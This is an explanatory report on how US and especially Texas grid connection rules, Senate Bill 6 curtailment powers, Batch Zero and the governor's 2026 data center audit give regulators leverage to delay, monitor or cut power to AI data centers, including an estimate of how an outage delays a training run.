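# Grid connection rules and utility data as leverage over AI data centers

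## How a data center gets grid power, and who can refuse, watch or cut it

A data center is a building that houses computers and their cooling and electrical equipment. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most take their electricity from the public grid. Goldman Sachs estimates that US data centers needed 31 gigawatts in 2025 and will need 66 gigawatts in 2027 (Utility Dive, 2026). Developers can request several hundred megawatts for a single site, about as much as a small city uses, and some request more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

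Before a customer of that size can draw power from the grid, the local utility has to build the connection, and in many regions a grid operator, which balances supply and demand over the region, has to agree to it. Public regulators set the price and terms. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the grid operator for about 90% of the demand in Texas, and PJM fills the same role across 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. Engineers and regulators wrote the connection rules to keep the grid reliable and to settle who pays for new lines and power plants, not to oversee AI. But the rules let certain bodies delay a data center, learn how much power it uses and when, and cut its supply. A government that wanted to oversee AI could try to use those powers.

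Federal and state regulators divide authority over electricity in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and transmission across state lines, while state utility commissions oversee sales to final customers. In June 2026 FERC wrote that states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large loads, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the projects. The extent of federal authority over the connection itself remains in dispute. The Texas grid has only limited ties to its neighbors, so its operator, ERCOT, falls largely outside FERC's jurisdiction (Rhodes and Weber, *The Texas Flex*, 2026). The Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT instead.

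The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets technical standards that power plants and grid companies must follow, including in Texas. Data centers did not even have to register with NERC as of June 2026, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a study for a nonprofit association of grid engineers. NERC is due to finish its first registration criteria and standards for computing loads by the end of December 2026.

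### From first request to full power

A company that wants to run a 300-megawatt data center in Texas would go through a grid connection process that Thomas and Matevosyan call the most formalized in the country. The process covers any site with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more, which is the state's definition of a large load.

The company applies to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines, and the utility informs ERCOT. The application gives the location, the peak demand, the schedule for increasing demand, and technical data on how the equipment behaves. State law also requires a study fee of at least $100,000. Under rules that ERCOT (2026) brought into force in July, the company must also disclose any similar request it is pursuing in Texas, its progress on permits, its backup generators and how it plans to procure power. None of this information concerns what the computers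 will compute. ERCOT asks for the type of load because a data center and a hydrogen plant behave differently on the grid, and a change from one to the other can require a new study, as ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains. But the category is only "data center", and Rhodes and Weber note that ERCOT's figures do not separate AI from other uses.

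Engineers then study how the data center would affect the grid. They test whether lines would overload or voltages would move out of range, whether the grid would stay stable if the whole load disconnected at once, and whether circuit breakers could still interrupt a fault. For AI sites, they increasingly also simulate rapid swings in demand, because training runs can set off grid oscillations that can damage generators. In most of the country, the utility does these studies, sometimes jointly with a grid operator. Thomas's slide deck *ESIG Large Load Task Force* gives a study time of 3 to 12 months for a utility that runs its own system and 6 to 24 months where a regional grid operator takes part.

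Texas utilities used to study each project separately, and ERCOT reviewed the results. Since July 2026 ERCOT has handled eligible projects together, in a first round called Batch Zero. It will assign each project a number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. The 300-megawatt site might get 120 megawatts in 2028 and the full amount in 2031, once new lines are in service. If the grid could carry less than 100 megawatts for it in a given year, its ordinary allocation for that year would be zero. ERCOT has said it will miss the original April 2027 deadline for these results because an audit ordered by the governor interrupted the work.

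To show that its project is serious, the company must also have a deed, purchase agreement or long lease for the land, and post financial security against the cost of grid upgrades. If a project enters Batch Zero with its older studies complete, and those studies name upgrades without estimating their cost, the default security is $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for 300 megawatts. The utility may accept cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company with a sound credit rating. The company pays separately for the line and substation work needed to connect it to the grid. Sums like these deter a speculator who holds an option on a field but are a minor expense for a large technology company.

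The data center then signs two kinds of contract. The interconnection agreement, with the utility, sets out who builds what, who pays and by when. The service agreement sets the price of electricity and the terms of supply, usually under a tariff, a public document that the state commission has approved. When the commission reviews a tariff, it considers whether the rates are fair to other customers. Arrangements vary by place. San Antonio's city-owned utility, CPS Energy, has its own six-step procedure, described in *Let's define the 6 steps in our large load interconnection process*, and also applies ERCOT's rules to requests above 75 megawatts. Construction is often the longest wait, because a major transmission line can take ten years, compared with two or three to develop a data center.

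A finished site cannot switch on without ERCOT's written approval, a step called energization. ERCOT first checks that the site appears correctly in its model of the grid, that a final stability assessment is complete, and that the telemetry (live measurements sent to the control room) works. In August 2026, seventeen large loads with a planned peak of about 6.6 gigawatts had passed every earlier step, but ERCOT was withholding approval until they had gone through the governor's audit.

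Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity use for billing. The site must also keep its demand within its commissioning plan, which sets a maximum for each year. If the site exceeds that maximum, the utility must tell ERCOT.

### Why the queue holds so many projects that nobody will build

Power plants also wait in an interconnection queue, which is older and more orderly than the one for customers. FERC standardized the procedure for large generators in 2003. In 2023 it told grid companies to study projects in groups and favor those that could show they had land and money, and said the companies would face penalties for late studies. No equivalent federal rules exist for customers. PowerHouse Hillwood, a data center developer, complained to FERC about the lack of such rules in 2026, during a dispute with the Illinois utility ComEd over the timing of a security deposit.

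The regional grid operator usually runs the queue for large generators. Customers apply to individual utilities, and the grid operator may learn the details late. A generator in Texas can connect before the grid has room for its full output if it accepts that ERCOT will sometimes order it to produce less. A data center that wants power around the clock normally has to wait for the necessary lines, unless it accepts non-firm service, which the utility or grid operator may interrupt under agreed conditions.

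ERCOT's queue of large loads had reached about 474 gigawatts by August 2026, some 90% of it data centers. The highest demand ERCOT has served is 85.5 gigawatts. Rhodes and Weber, using a slightly earlier figure of 446 gigawatts, calculated that supplying the whole queue would require building all of the country's new power plants in Texas, at roughly twice the current national pace. In November 2025, ERCOT counted 5.3 gigawatts from the queue as running, around 2% of the queue at the time.

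Many of the other connection requests are speculative or duplicates. An industry representative said in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) that joining the queue in Texas took little more than an information form. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025 through a process designed for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. Some applicants hold land and hope to sell their place in the queue to a real data center company. Others file several applications for one facility because they cannot tell which will succeed. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey described developers taking a single project to five or more utilities in St. John's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*. The utilities do not share information about these requests, and in early 2025 there was no public register that would have revealed the duplicates. Utilities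 also have a reason not to check closely, since most earn a guaranteed profit on what they build.

Speculative and duplicate requests slow down genuine projects. Each new request changes what the local grid needs, so a study can be out of date almost as soon as it is finished, and engineers have to repeat it. These requests also make the queue a poor guide to future computing, because an entry is weak evidence that a data center will ever be built. If a developer has requested power for the same project at five sites, a refusal in one county may only affect which site is used.

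### The gate, the meter and the switch

Leverage over a grid customer consists of three separate powers: the power to refuse a connection, delay it or attach conditions (the gate), the power to learn what is at a site and how it runs (the meter), and the power to reduce or stop the supply (the switch). How useful each one is depends on who holds it, what triggers it, how fast it works, and what the customer can do instead.

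The utility is the first to decide whether a data center can connect to the grid. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, also has a say, and the state commission sets the rules both must follow. They review a data center's demand only when the customer makes a request. An existing data center that replaces its web servers with AI chips doesn't need to make a new request if it stays within its approved demand. In Texas, adding less than 75 megawatts at a connected site doesn't usually trigger the large-load process either. Review takes months or years, and the delay alone hurts an industry that is trying to build quickly.

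The grounds for refusal are narrow. The electricity lawyer Abe Silverman told St. John that nobody wants to be the "electricity nanny" who decides which customers deserve power. When Basin Electric, a cooperative in North Dakota, asked FERC for permission to charge cryptocurrency miners more than other large customers, FERC refused because Basin had not justified the difference. Regulators can treat computing differently if they can identify a cost or a risk to the grid, as Texas has done with technical rules for large computing loads. Dislike of what the computers do would be a much weaker legal reason. A customer who expects trouble can apply elsewhere, generate its own power or make its request look smaller. Thomas and Matevosyan report that some developers in New York have split projects into facilities of about 35 megawatts to stay under an 80-megawatt threshold for study.

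Once a data center is energized, its meter records its power use continuously. The utility holds the billing data, and the grid operator often sees live telemetry as well. Some operators want much finer detail. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, requires large loads to install phasor measurement units, which sample the state of the grid many times a second. ERCOT classes customer-specific connection data as protected information, so an AI regulator would need its own legal right to see it. But grid companies' own information has gaps. Many told NERC that they receive late or incomplete information about large loads, including about generators on the customer's side of the meter. Such generators, or batteries, can also hide part of a site's consumption from the utility.

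Cutting power to a data center is physically simple. In Texas, a large load on the transmission system must connect through breakers that the transmission operator controls remotely, and a breaker opens in a fraction of a second. The grounds for disconnection are mostly emergencies, which Texas's 2025 curtailment law covers, and breaches of technical rules. Under a July 2026 Texas rule, ERCOT can disconnect a large computing load that poses an imminent risk to the grid and keep it off until the owner proves compliance. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued that the state's utility commission had no authority to impose such duties on retail customers. The commission's staff answered that delegated authority was enough, and the commission approved the rule unanimously.

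A contract can also let a utility cut a data center's power. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, calls full control of the breaker "non-negotiable" for data centers that want a faster connection. Operators have reason to use that control sparingly, since suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can disrupt the grid and may damage the customer's hardware. Software can reduce demand more gently, but it needs the data center's cooperation. In a British test, a program from the company Emerald AI cut an AI workload's power use by more than a third in under a minute.

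### Four ways to supply a site

A site with no power source besides the grid stops running when its grid supply is cut. Bitcoin miners often accept this because an interruption costs them only the income from the lost hours.

A backed-up site normally runs on the grid but has batteries and generators for outages. In July 2024, a routine fault on a line in northern Virginia led 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, without any order to do so, which took 1,500 megawatts of load off the grid. The load took a few hours to return completely. The episode shows how easily a backed-up site can outlast a brief power cut, although its fuel supplies and the generator hours its air permits allow limit how long it can last.

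A co-located site is built beside a power plant that supplies it directly. Amazon's campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began this way, buying power from the plant's majority owner, Talen Energy. Most co-located sites keep a grid connection, but a different party controls it than at a stand-alone site. In Texas, the company that schedules the plant's output controls the breaker between a co-located load and the grid, while the transmission operator controls a stand-alone data center's breaker. Texas also lets some co-located sites accept a cap on what they draw from the grid and grow beyond it using their own generation, so the cap limits the burden on the grid but not the total amount of computing.

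An off-grid site has no connection to the public grid, even for emergencies. A small example is a bitcoin mine in a shipping container at a remote oil well, powered by burning waste gas. Its owner files no request with a utility, and the site has no utility meter to read or grid breaker to open.

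## Texas Senate Bill 6: cutting off large loads in a grid emergency

Texas Senate Bill 6 sets out ways to reduce the power that data centers and other large customers draw when electricity runs short. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, 2025, and it took effect immediately. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, contains four separate powers that cover different customers and apply at different stages of a shortage. One of them is a voluntary program that pays its participants. News reports often call the bill a "kill switch" law, which wrongly suggests that it created a single power.

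The House passed the bill 103 to 25, and the Senate approved the final version 31 to 0. The sponsors' main reason was growth in electricity demand. Their statement of intent, in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), cites an ERCOT estimate that Texas would add 130 to 150 gigawatts of demand by 2030, well over its 2024 peak. Supporters also wanted to protect households. The House committee that handled an earlier version argued, in an analysis published by the Texas Legislature, that residential customers would face less risk of outages if large loads shared the cuts during a shortage.

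### Four powers at different stages of a shortage

As reserves shrink, ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert and calls on the extra generation and demand reductions that companies have contracted to supply. If that is not enough, it orders firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

Section 39.170(a) of the Utilities Code covers firm load shed, the last step in a grid emergency. ERCOT assigns each utility a share of the cut, which utilities usually meet by switching off neighborhood lines in turn. A data center connected directly to the high-voltage transmission network does not use those lines, so it can keep running while nearby homes lose power. Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing such customers during firm load shed, and to install any equipment this requires before a new customer connects. The utility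 must confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the cut, but the customer has no veto and the law sets no minimum notice.

This requirement, in section 39.170(a), has no minimum size, so it covers even a 20-megawatt data center that connects at transmission voltage in 2026. *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), by the grid operator ERCOT, describes the law as a set of tools for managing users of 75 megawatts or more, but that threshold applies only to the other three powers. The law firm Butler Snow likewise concludes in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* that the requirement covers all non-critical loads at transmission voltage that connect after December 31, 2025. Because of that cutoff date, even a 500-megawatt site that connected in 2024 is outside the requirement.

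Section 37.0561(e) applies a step earlier. Once ERCOT has used all its available market services, except those that stabilize the grid's frequency, it may direct a utility to make certain large loads either start their backup generators or curtail. The rule covers sites above 75 megawatts that request a new or larger connection and have backup generators able to carry at least half of their demand, unless those generators can export power to the grid. A data center with no generators is therefore not subject to this order, although it could still lose its supply in firm load shed. One with full backup can comply by running its generators, without shutting down any computers.

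Section 39.170(b) requires ERCOT to buy demand reductions competitively from large loads willing to sell them, and to give at least 24 hours' notice before calling on them. A participant must then stay curtailed until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let it return. The law excludes customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise, as many bitcoin miners do, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for a reduction it would get anyway. An AI company in the middle of an important training run can decline to take part.

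Section 39.169 covers co-location, in which a new data center takes power directly from an existing plant. Because this leaves less power for everyone else on the grid, the plant's owner must notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effects. The state's utility commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. If the plant could previously supply power on demand, the conditions must let ERCOT call that capacity back before an expected emergency. They may also require the data center to reduce its load.

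| | Shutoff in firm load shed, 39.170(a) | Backup or curtail, 37.0561(e) | Paid reductions, 39.170(b) | Co-location conditions, 39.169 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Firm load shed | Shortage that remains after ERCOT has used its market services | Anticipated emergency | Actual or anticipated emergency, under the terms of each approval |
| Notice | No minimum | "Reasonable notice" | At least 24 hours | Set case by case; 30 minutes to comply so far |
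| Who gives the order | ERCOT orders the cut; the utility applies it to customers | ERCOT, through the utility | ERCOT | ERCOT |
| Who acts | The utility, under its protocol | The customer | The customer | The data center and the power plant |
| Exemptions | Critical industrial loads and critical natural gas facilities | Sites whose backup falls outside the definition; no one has to break emissions limits | Customers that respond to wholesale prices or sell another reliability service | Plants first registered with a co-located load; plants that the customer's parent company already majority-owned on January 1, 2025 |
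| Start | Loads connecting after December 31, 2025; protocols not begun in April 2026 | Needs a commission rule and an ERCOT threshold, not set in April 2026 | Rulemaking due to finish in October 2026 | Rule finished in March 2026 |

Most of this system was not yet in place in the spring of 2026. ERCOT's April progress report, *89th Legislative Session* (2026), listed work on the shutoff protocols as "Not Started". The grid operator was waiting to learn whether the commission would need to write a rule first. It had begun to draft procedures for ordering sites onto backup power but had not set the threshold for warning them. In September, ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) announced an October 6 workshop on how curtailment would work in practice and how loads would register.

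Neither the April report nor ERCOT's June account of the law mentions a data center that has lost power under it, and in June ERCOT still described its curtailment messages in the future tense. A cut-off under Senate Bill 6 by that summer therefore looks unlikely, though these documents cannot rule one out. Utilities can open a breaker without the law, and ERCOT could order firm load shed long before 2025. The law adds a duty to prepare for cutting off customers that load shedding used to miss.

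### The wind farm case

The commission has moved fastest on the law's co-location provisions, finishing its rule, section 25.205, in March 2026. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), a co-located site may not earn money from demand response programs, which pay customers to use less power, or offer power from somewhere else in place of the plant beside it. If the arrangement leaves a shared transmission asset carrying at least 25% less power than expected, the companies involved can be liable for the cost.

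Webb (2026), in *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*, reported that the commissioners approved the first arrangement 5–0 in April. It joined a 265-megawatt data center to a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. In May they approved a 760-megawatt data center beside a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County. Both approvals require the data center to reduce its power use or switch to backup generation, and the power plant to return its full output to the grid, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT.

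ERCOT plans to send three messages in such an event. The first warns the plant and the data center that they may have to act, the second orders the change and starts the 30 minutes, and the third lets them return to normal. ERCOT has told the public that the messages don't necessarily signal a grid emergency, since it may use them to avoid one. A data center could therefore be ordered off the grid even when no household loses power.

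A harder case followed in July, when the developer Crusoe wanted to put a second data center behind the same wind farm, a 260-megawatt AI site to be built in partnership with Google. Crusoe had passed the role of customer to another company, Ensign Infrastructure. Together the two data centers could use about 525 megawatts, twice what the Goodnight wind farm can produce. ERCOT recommended requiring both to stop in an emergency. The companies called this double-counting because, in their view, the law allows the commission to make up for the generation that the grid loses, and the first data center's duty to curtail already did so.

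Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts when an emergency begins, and both data centers are running at full power. They use all of the wind power and take another 325 megawatts from the grid. If only the first data center stops, the second still uses all of the wind power, plus 60 megawatts from the grid. Before either site existed, those 200 megawatts would have gone to other customers, and they will again only if both sites stop. The commission used this reasoning when it sided with ERCOT.

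The companies' argument also has some merit. When the first data center stops, the load on the grid falls by 265 megawatts, about the most the wind farm can supply. The second data center then burdens the grid no more than an ordinary one of the same size, which would not have to disconnect within 30 minutes. ERCOT warned that the precedent could let developers pair very large computing sites with token generators and keep most of the load outside its control.

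The order therefore gives ERCOT control over far more demand than the paired plant can replace. Construction Dive reported that the second data center must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". The conditions bind any later owner of the site, and the commission will review them after three to five years. White & Case treats the 30-minute limit as a standard term of the co-location rule, but ERCOT describes it as a condition of the individual approvals. If ERCOT is right, the commission could set a different limit for the next site.

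Crusoe also argued that such fast shutdowns would damage its hardware, causing failures across clusters of servers and possibly the loss of computed data. The commission did not accept this as a reason for an exception, and treated the risk as a commercial choice the developer had made in return for a quicker connection. Ensign objected to the ban on paid demand response because it thought the ban would deprive ERCOT of loads it could control during a shortage. The commission rejected that objection as well. A trade group for power companies and the gas producer BKV warned that the terms might discourage co-location, but the commission's staff argued that neither had standing. Senate Bill 6 limits these proceedings to the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the parties to the deal, so an AI regulator or a public interest group could not take part either.

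Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that this kind of co-location now "essentially requires full backup capacity". Talley later explained that this meant enough generation to power the whole data center for a meaningful period, and called it an untested assumption. If Talley is right, the order will make the grid more secure and AI sites less dependent on it.

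### Disconnection for failing to stay connected

A separate set of Texas rules covers data centers that disconnect from the grid without being ordered to. Servers are sensitive to voltage, so their owners program them to disconnect or pause when it dips. A fault on a single power line can cause a brief dip over a wide area. If many data centers react at once, the grid suddenly has much more generation than demand, which can destabilize it. The loss of 60 data centers in Virginia in 2024 began this way. ERCOT has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 megawatts of large computing load dropped off after a voltage or frequency disturbance, Utility Dive reported.

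In July 2026 the Texas commission approved rules that require large computing loads to "ride through" such disturbances, meaning that they must stay connected and stable. This requirement is compatible with the power in Senate Bill 6 to order sites onto their own generators, because ERCOT can prepare for a 500-megawatt drop in demand that it orders, but not for one that happens without warning in a fraction of a second.

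An operator whose site fails to ride through a disturbance faces no immediate penalty. According to Kenteel Engineering, quoted in Utility Dive, the operator has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find and report the cause, another 90 days to write a plan to correct it, and 180 days to carry out the approved plan. That adds up to almost a year, and ERCOT can allow longer. But regardless of this timetable, ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk and keep it off until the owner proves compliance.

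The ride-through rules are the strongest of the Texas powers for pressuring an operator, because a cutoff under them has no fixed end. Emergency curtailment ends when the shortage does, but under the ride-through rules the operator has to change something and prove it before the power returns. That is closer to how a safety regulator would want to treat a dangerous AI project. However, the proof concerns only voltage and frequency, so a company could train any model it liked on servers that met the standard.

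Industry groups objected to the rules on grounds that would apply even more strongly to an AI mandate. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large power users, pointed out that companies agree to follow ERCOT's rules as a condition of trading in the wholesale market, but retail customers have made no such agreement. It also said that ERCOT lacked the expertise to regulate complex equipment inside private businesses. The commission's staff defended ERCOT's delegated authority by citing these loads' undisputed effect on the grid. ERCOT could hardly use that argument to justify regulating the content of a training run.

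Another complaint came from the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies. It said that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and that nobody had shown they would work at the necessary scale. At that price, batteries for a 300-megawatt site would cost more than $480 million.

### A one-day cut in a 100-day training run

Suppose a company is training an AI model at a new 300-megawatt data center in Texas. The run should take 100 days. At the end of day 50, a grid emergency cuts the site's supply for 24 hours.

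Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current parameters and everything else needed to continue from that point. An outage delays the run by its own length, plus the time needed to redo the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to restart the machines. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour and needs two hours to restart, a 24-hour outage delays the run by up to 24 + 1 + 2 = 27 hours. With 30 minutes' notice, the operators can probably save a final checkpoint before the power goes out, which reduces the delay to about 26 hours.

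| What the company has in place | Delay to the run |
| --- | --- |
| No checkpoints | About 51 days |
| A checkpoint once a day, no notice | Up to 50 hours |
| A checkpoint every hour, no notice | Up to 27 hours |
| A final checkpoint after 30 minutes' notice | About 26 hours |
| Generators for half the load, at half speed | About 12 hours |
| Generators for the full load | None |

The row without checkpoints is there for comparison. No competent team would run thousands of chips for 50 days without saving its progress, because chips and network links fail during long runs even with a perfect power supply. The precautions against those failures also protect the run against a power cut.

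A 27-hour delay would waste about $10.8 million of computing, compared with $960 million for the whole run. This is a rough estimate based on a site with 200,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, and a value of $2 for an hour on one chip. The hardware damage that Crusoe warned about would add to this cost, and if a fast shutdown broke many servers, repairs could take longer than the outage itself. But the company would have time for an orderly shutdown if ERCOT gave it the same notice as co-located sites.

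If a data center has backup generators, and batteries keep the servers running until they start, training continues and the company pays mainly for fuel. Running 300 megawatts for 24 hours takes 7,200 megawatt-hours. At roughly 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, that is about 500,000 gallons, or 60 tanker trucks. At $4 a gallon, the fuel costs about $2 million, much less than the value of the computing time it saves. A company that already owns the generators would therefore want to use them. But a storm could keep the fuel trucks away, and Senate Bill 6 does not exempt anyone from emissions limits.

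If the company had generators for only half the load, it could still run half of its chips, or all of them more slowly, and lose about half a day of progress. It might instead shut down other work at the site and give all the remaining power to the training run. ERCOT would see the same reduction in demand in each case.

A longer emergency would delay the same run only in proportion to its length. Many Texas homes went without power for days during the winter storm of February 2021. Three days without grid power or backup would delay the run by a little over three days. ERCOT would have to order nearly 90 separate one-day cuts to double the length of the run.

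### Whether Texas can stop a training run

Senate Bill 6 lets Texas stop a training run only for a few hours or days, and only at a data center that the law covers and that has too little backup power to continue. ERCOT can act only during a shortage or when it expects one. The legislature created this power to ration scarce electricity, and the commission may attach conditions to co-location only as far as grid reliability requires. If Texas officials learned that a company was training a dangerous model while the grid had plenty of spare generation, none of the law's four powers would let them cut the company's electricity supply.

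During a real shortage, officials might have some choice about whom to cut off. Section 39.170(a) does not rank customers, so a utility could perhaps write a protocol that disconnects data centers before factories. But the utility would have trouble singling out AI training, because it knows a site only as a data center. Its cuts could stop a hospital's records system or a bank's payments while a training run elsewhere continues.

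The legislature could let the state go further by adding a new trigger for disconnection, such as a finding by an AI safety agency. It could also copy the ride-through rules and keep a site disconnected until its owner complied. The remotely controlled breaker at a large site works the same way whatever the reason for the order. Companies would very likely challenge such an order in court. Even if they lost, the breaker would only disconnect the data center from the grid. To stop the computing, the state would also need authority over the on-site generators, and under Senate Bill 6 starting those generators is one of the accepted ways to obey.

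The current law may push developers to generate more of their own power. White & Case expects that the duty to shut down within 30 minutes could encourage long-duration storage and power systems fully disconnected from the grid. Off-grid gas turbines totaling 933 megawatts are already under construction on the larger site around Crusoe's two data centers, considerably more than the two would use together.

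## What data centers must disclose: the Texas audit and electricity reporting

Several questions in the Texas connection process described earlier come from Senate Bill 6, which also contains the emergency powers. The bill requires large-load customers to report similar connection requests, describe their backup generators and show site control, meaning a legal right to the land.

Developers must report duplicate requests only if those requests are also in Texas and could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. A developer that has asked for 300 megawatts in each of Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, but intends to build only one data center, does not have to tell its Texas utility about the other two requests. Developers may also withhold or anonymize details that competitors could use.

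Few people can see these disclosures. Under the text published by the Texas Legislature, a utility may share what it learns about duplicate requests only with the commission and ERCOT. ERCOT may also inspect anything else the utility has collected to check compliance with the transmission planning standards. Any customer-specific information it obtains this way is exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or a neighbor cannot obtain it through a records request.

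### Batch Zero and the September 2026 rule

ERCOT needs this information because requests affect one another. Suppose a transmission line has room for another 400 megawatts, and two developers each ask for 300. The line has enough room for either request alone, so engineers who study them separately won't see that it would overload if both data centers were built.

Batch Zero, the group study described earlier, is meant to prevent this. The commission approved it on June 18, 2026. ERCOT (2026) described itself as the first grid operator in the country to assess large customers in a batch. It places each request in one of three classes. A "base load" already has adequate studies, so engineers take it as given. A "studied load" competes for the remaining capacity. Everything else waits for the next round, Batch 1, which should open for applications in summer 2027. ERCOT expects to publish a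 transmission plan for all of Batch Zero that fall.

To qualify, a developer must attest to much more than Senate Bill 6 lists. Depending on its route into the batch, it may have to declare that it has ordered any equipment with a delivery time of 18 months or more, signed binding contracts with its builders, obtained its permits and confirmed who will use the power. ERCOT (2026) told the commission in August that it could ask for the documents behind these declarations, such as purchase orders, organizational charts and the contract with the end-use customer. That contract would be of most interest to an AI regulator, because developers often apply through a company created for a single project and the contract may name the AI company behind it. If the customer is a cloud provider, though, the regulator still would not know who the provider's own customers are.

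The commission adopted its permanent rule for large loads on September 18, 2026, and it is milder than the March draft. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave developers more time to meet their schedules. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), which draws on DiGangi's report, has the fullest comparison of the two versions.

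| | March draft | Rule adopted in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonrefundable fee | $50,000 per megawatt | None |
| Initial study fee | Rises with the size of the request | $100,000 for everyone |
| When the utility must tell ERCOT about unused capacity | After a delay of six months | After a delay of 24 months |
| Security left over after unpaid bills | The developer loses most of it | The developer gets it back |

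The draft's fee would have been $15 million for a 300-megawatt site, on top of the refundable security that Batch Zero requires. The change to the last row could matter about as much. If a developer had posted $15 million in security and abandoned the project owing $5 million, the draft would have returned 20% of the remaining $10 million, or $2 million, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The adopted rule returns all $10 million.

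Utilities had their own reason to dislike the draft: it would have subtracted the forfeited money from their rate base, the investment on which regulators let them earn a profit. Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) quotes lawyers who expected this to reduce utilities' earnings, potentially by a significant amount.

The longer deadline also makes the queue harder to interpret. The 24 months run from the energization schedule as a whole, so a utility can know for almost two years that a data center is late without having to tell ERCOT. During that time, ERCOT's records may show 300 megawatts reserved for AI at a site where nothing has been built.

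### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the heads of the commission and ERCOT, telling them to audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more. Abbott said the purpose was to keep the grid stable, and complained that some data centers had failed to comply with a recent commission survey of their water and power use. Any project that broke the applicable rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

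Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, lists the information that Abbott wanted about each project:

- who owns it and who has a controlling interest
- whether it will supply its own power or rely on the grid, its projected annual and peak consumption, and its progress on generators
- its projected water use, where the water will come from, and how it will cool its equipment
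- the tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic, emergency planning and its distance from neighbors

Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that data center projects could be denied access to the grid if they did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and community effects.

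ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It withheld the notices, due on August 7, that would have told developers their class. It also stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, which held up the seventeen finished or nearly finished projects described earlier. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) explains that ERCOT had already planned to check the applications, and that Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. ERCOT had meant to tell developers their class first and verify their claims afterward.

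The commission then let part of the process continue. On August 10 ERCOT asked for three exceptions to its own deadlines, and *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (ERCOT, 2026) announced on August 21 that the commission had granted them. The first allowed ERCOT to classify projects provisionally by the end of August. The second let ERCOT include six projects totaling 1,959 megawatts in the August round of a quarterly test of whether the grid would stay stable as new loads connect. Projects must go through this test before they can switch on, and these six would have missed the round, and with it their planned start in early 2027, only because their classification was late. The third gave ERCOT more time to point out faults in developers' technical models, only about 18% of which had been acceptable at first review.

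Under Abbott's order, ERCOT could still approve a large factory, and utilities could keep connecting data centers below 75 megawatts. Utility Dive (2026) called the order a moratorium, while Gibson Dunn told clients it was not one. Both descriptions are partly right, since the order stopped the largest data centers from connecting for several months but did not forbid anyone from building or applying.

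ERCOT split the work into two inquiries. One checks whether roughly 300 large loads meet the conditions for Batch Zero. Novaknown put their combined demand at about 200 gigawatts, and about 90% of them are data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT may inspect the sites of some projects that want power before April 2027. The other inquiry, the community impact review, covers Abbott's wider questions and includes facilities as small as 25 megawatts. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts, with a combined demand of 8,766 megawatts. ERCOT released its questions on September 18, the radio journalist Natalie Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*.

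ERCOT is to file a report on each inquiry by December 10, 2026, and the commission meets a week later. Neither report had appeared by December 5. State environmental regulators had paused their own work on data center permits but were reviewing them again by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). ERCOT's separate pause was still to last until it had finished checking eligibility for Batch Zero.

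### How delay gets answers

Senate Bill 6 does not require applicants to disclose their water use, tax breaks or plans for noise. Abbott called for these disclosures in a letter, and on the day it arrived ERCOT stopped approving the projects that would have to make them. Approval to connect to the grid had not depended on answering the commission's earlier survey, which some data centers apparently ignored.

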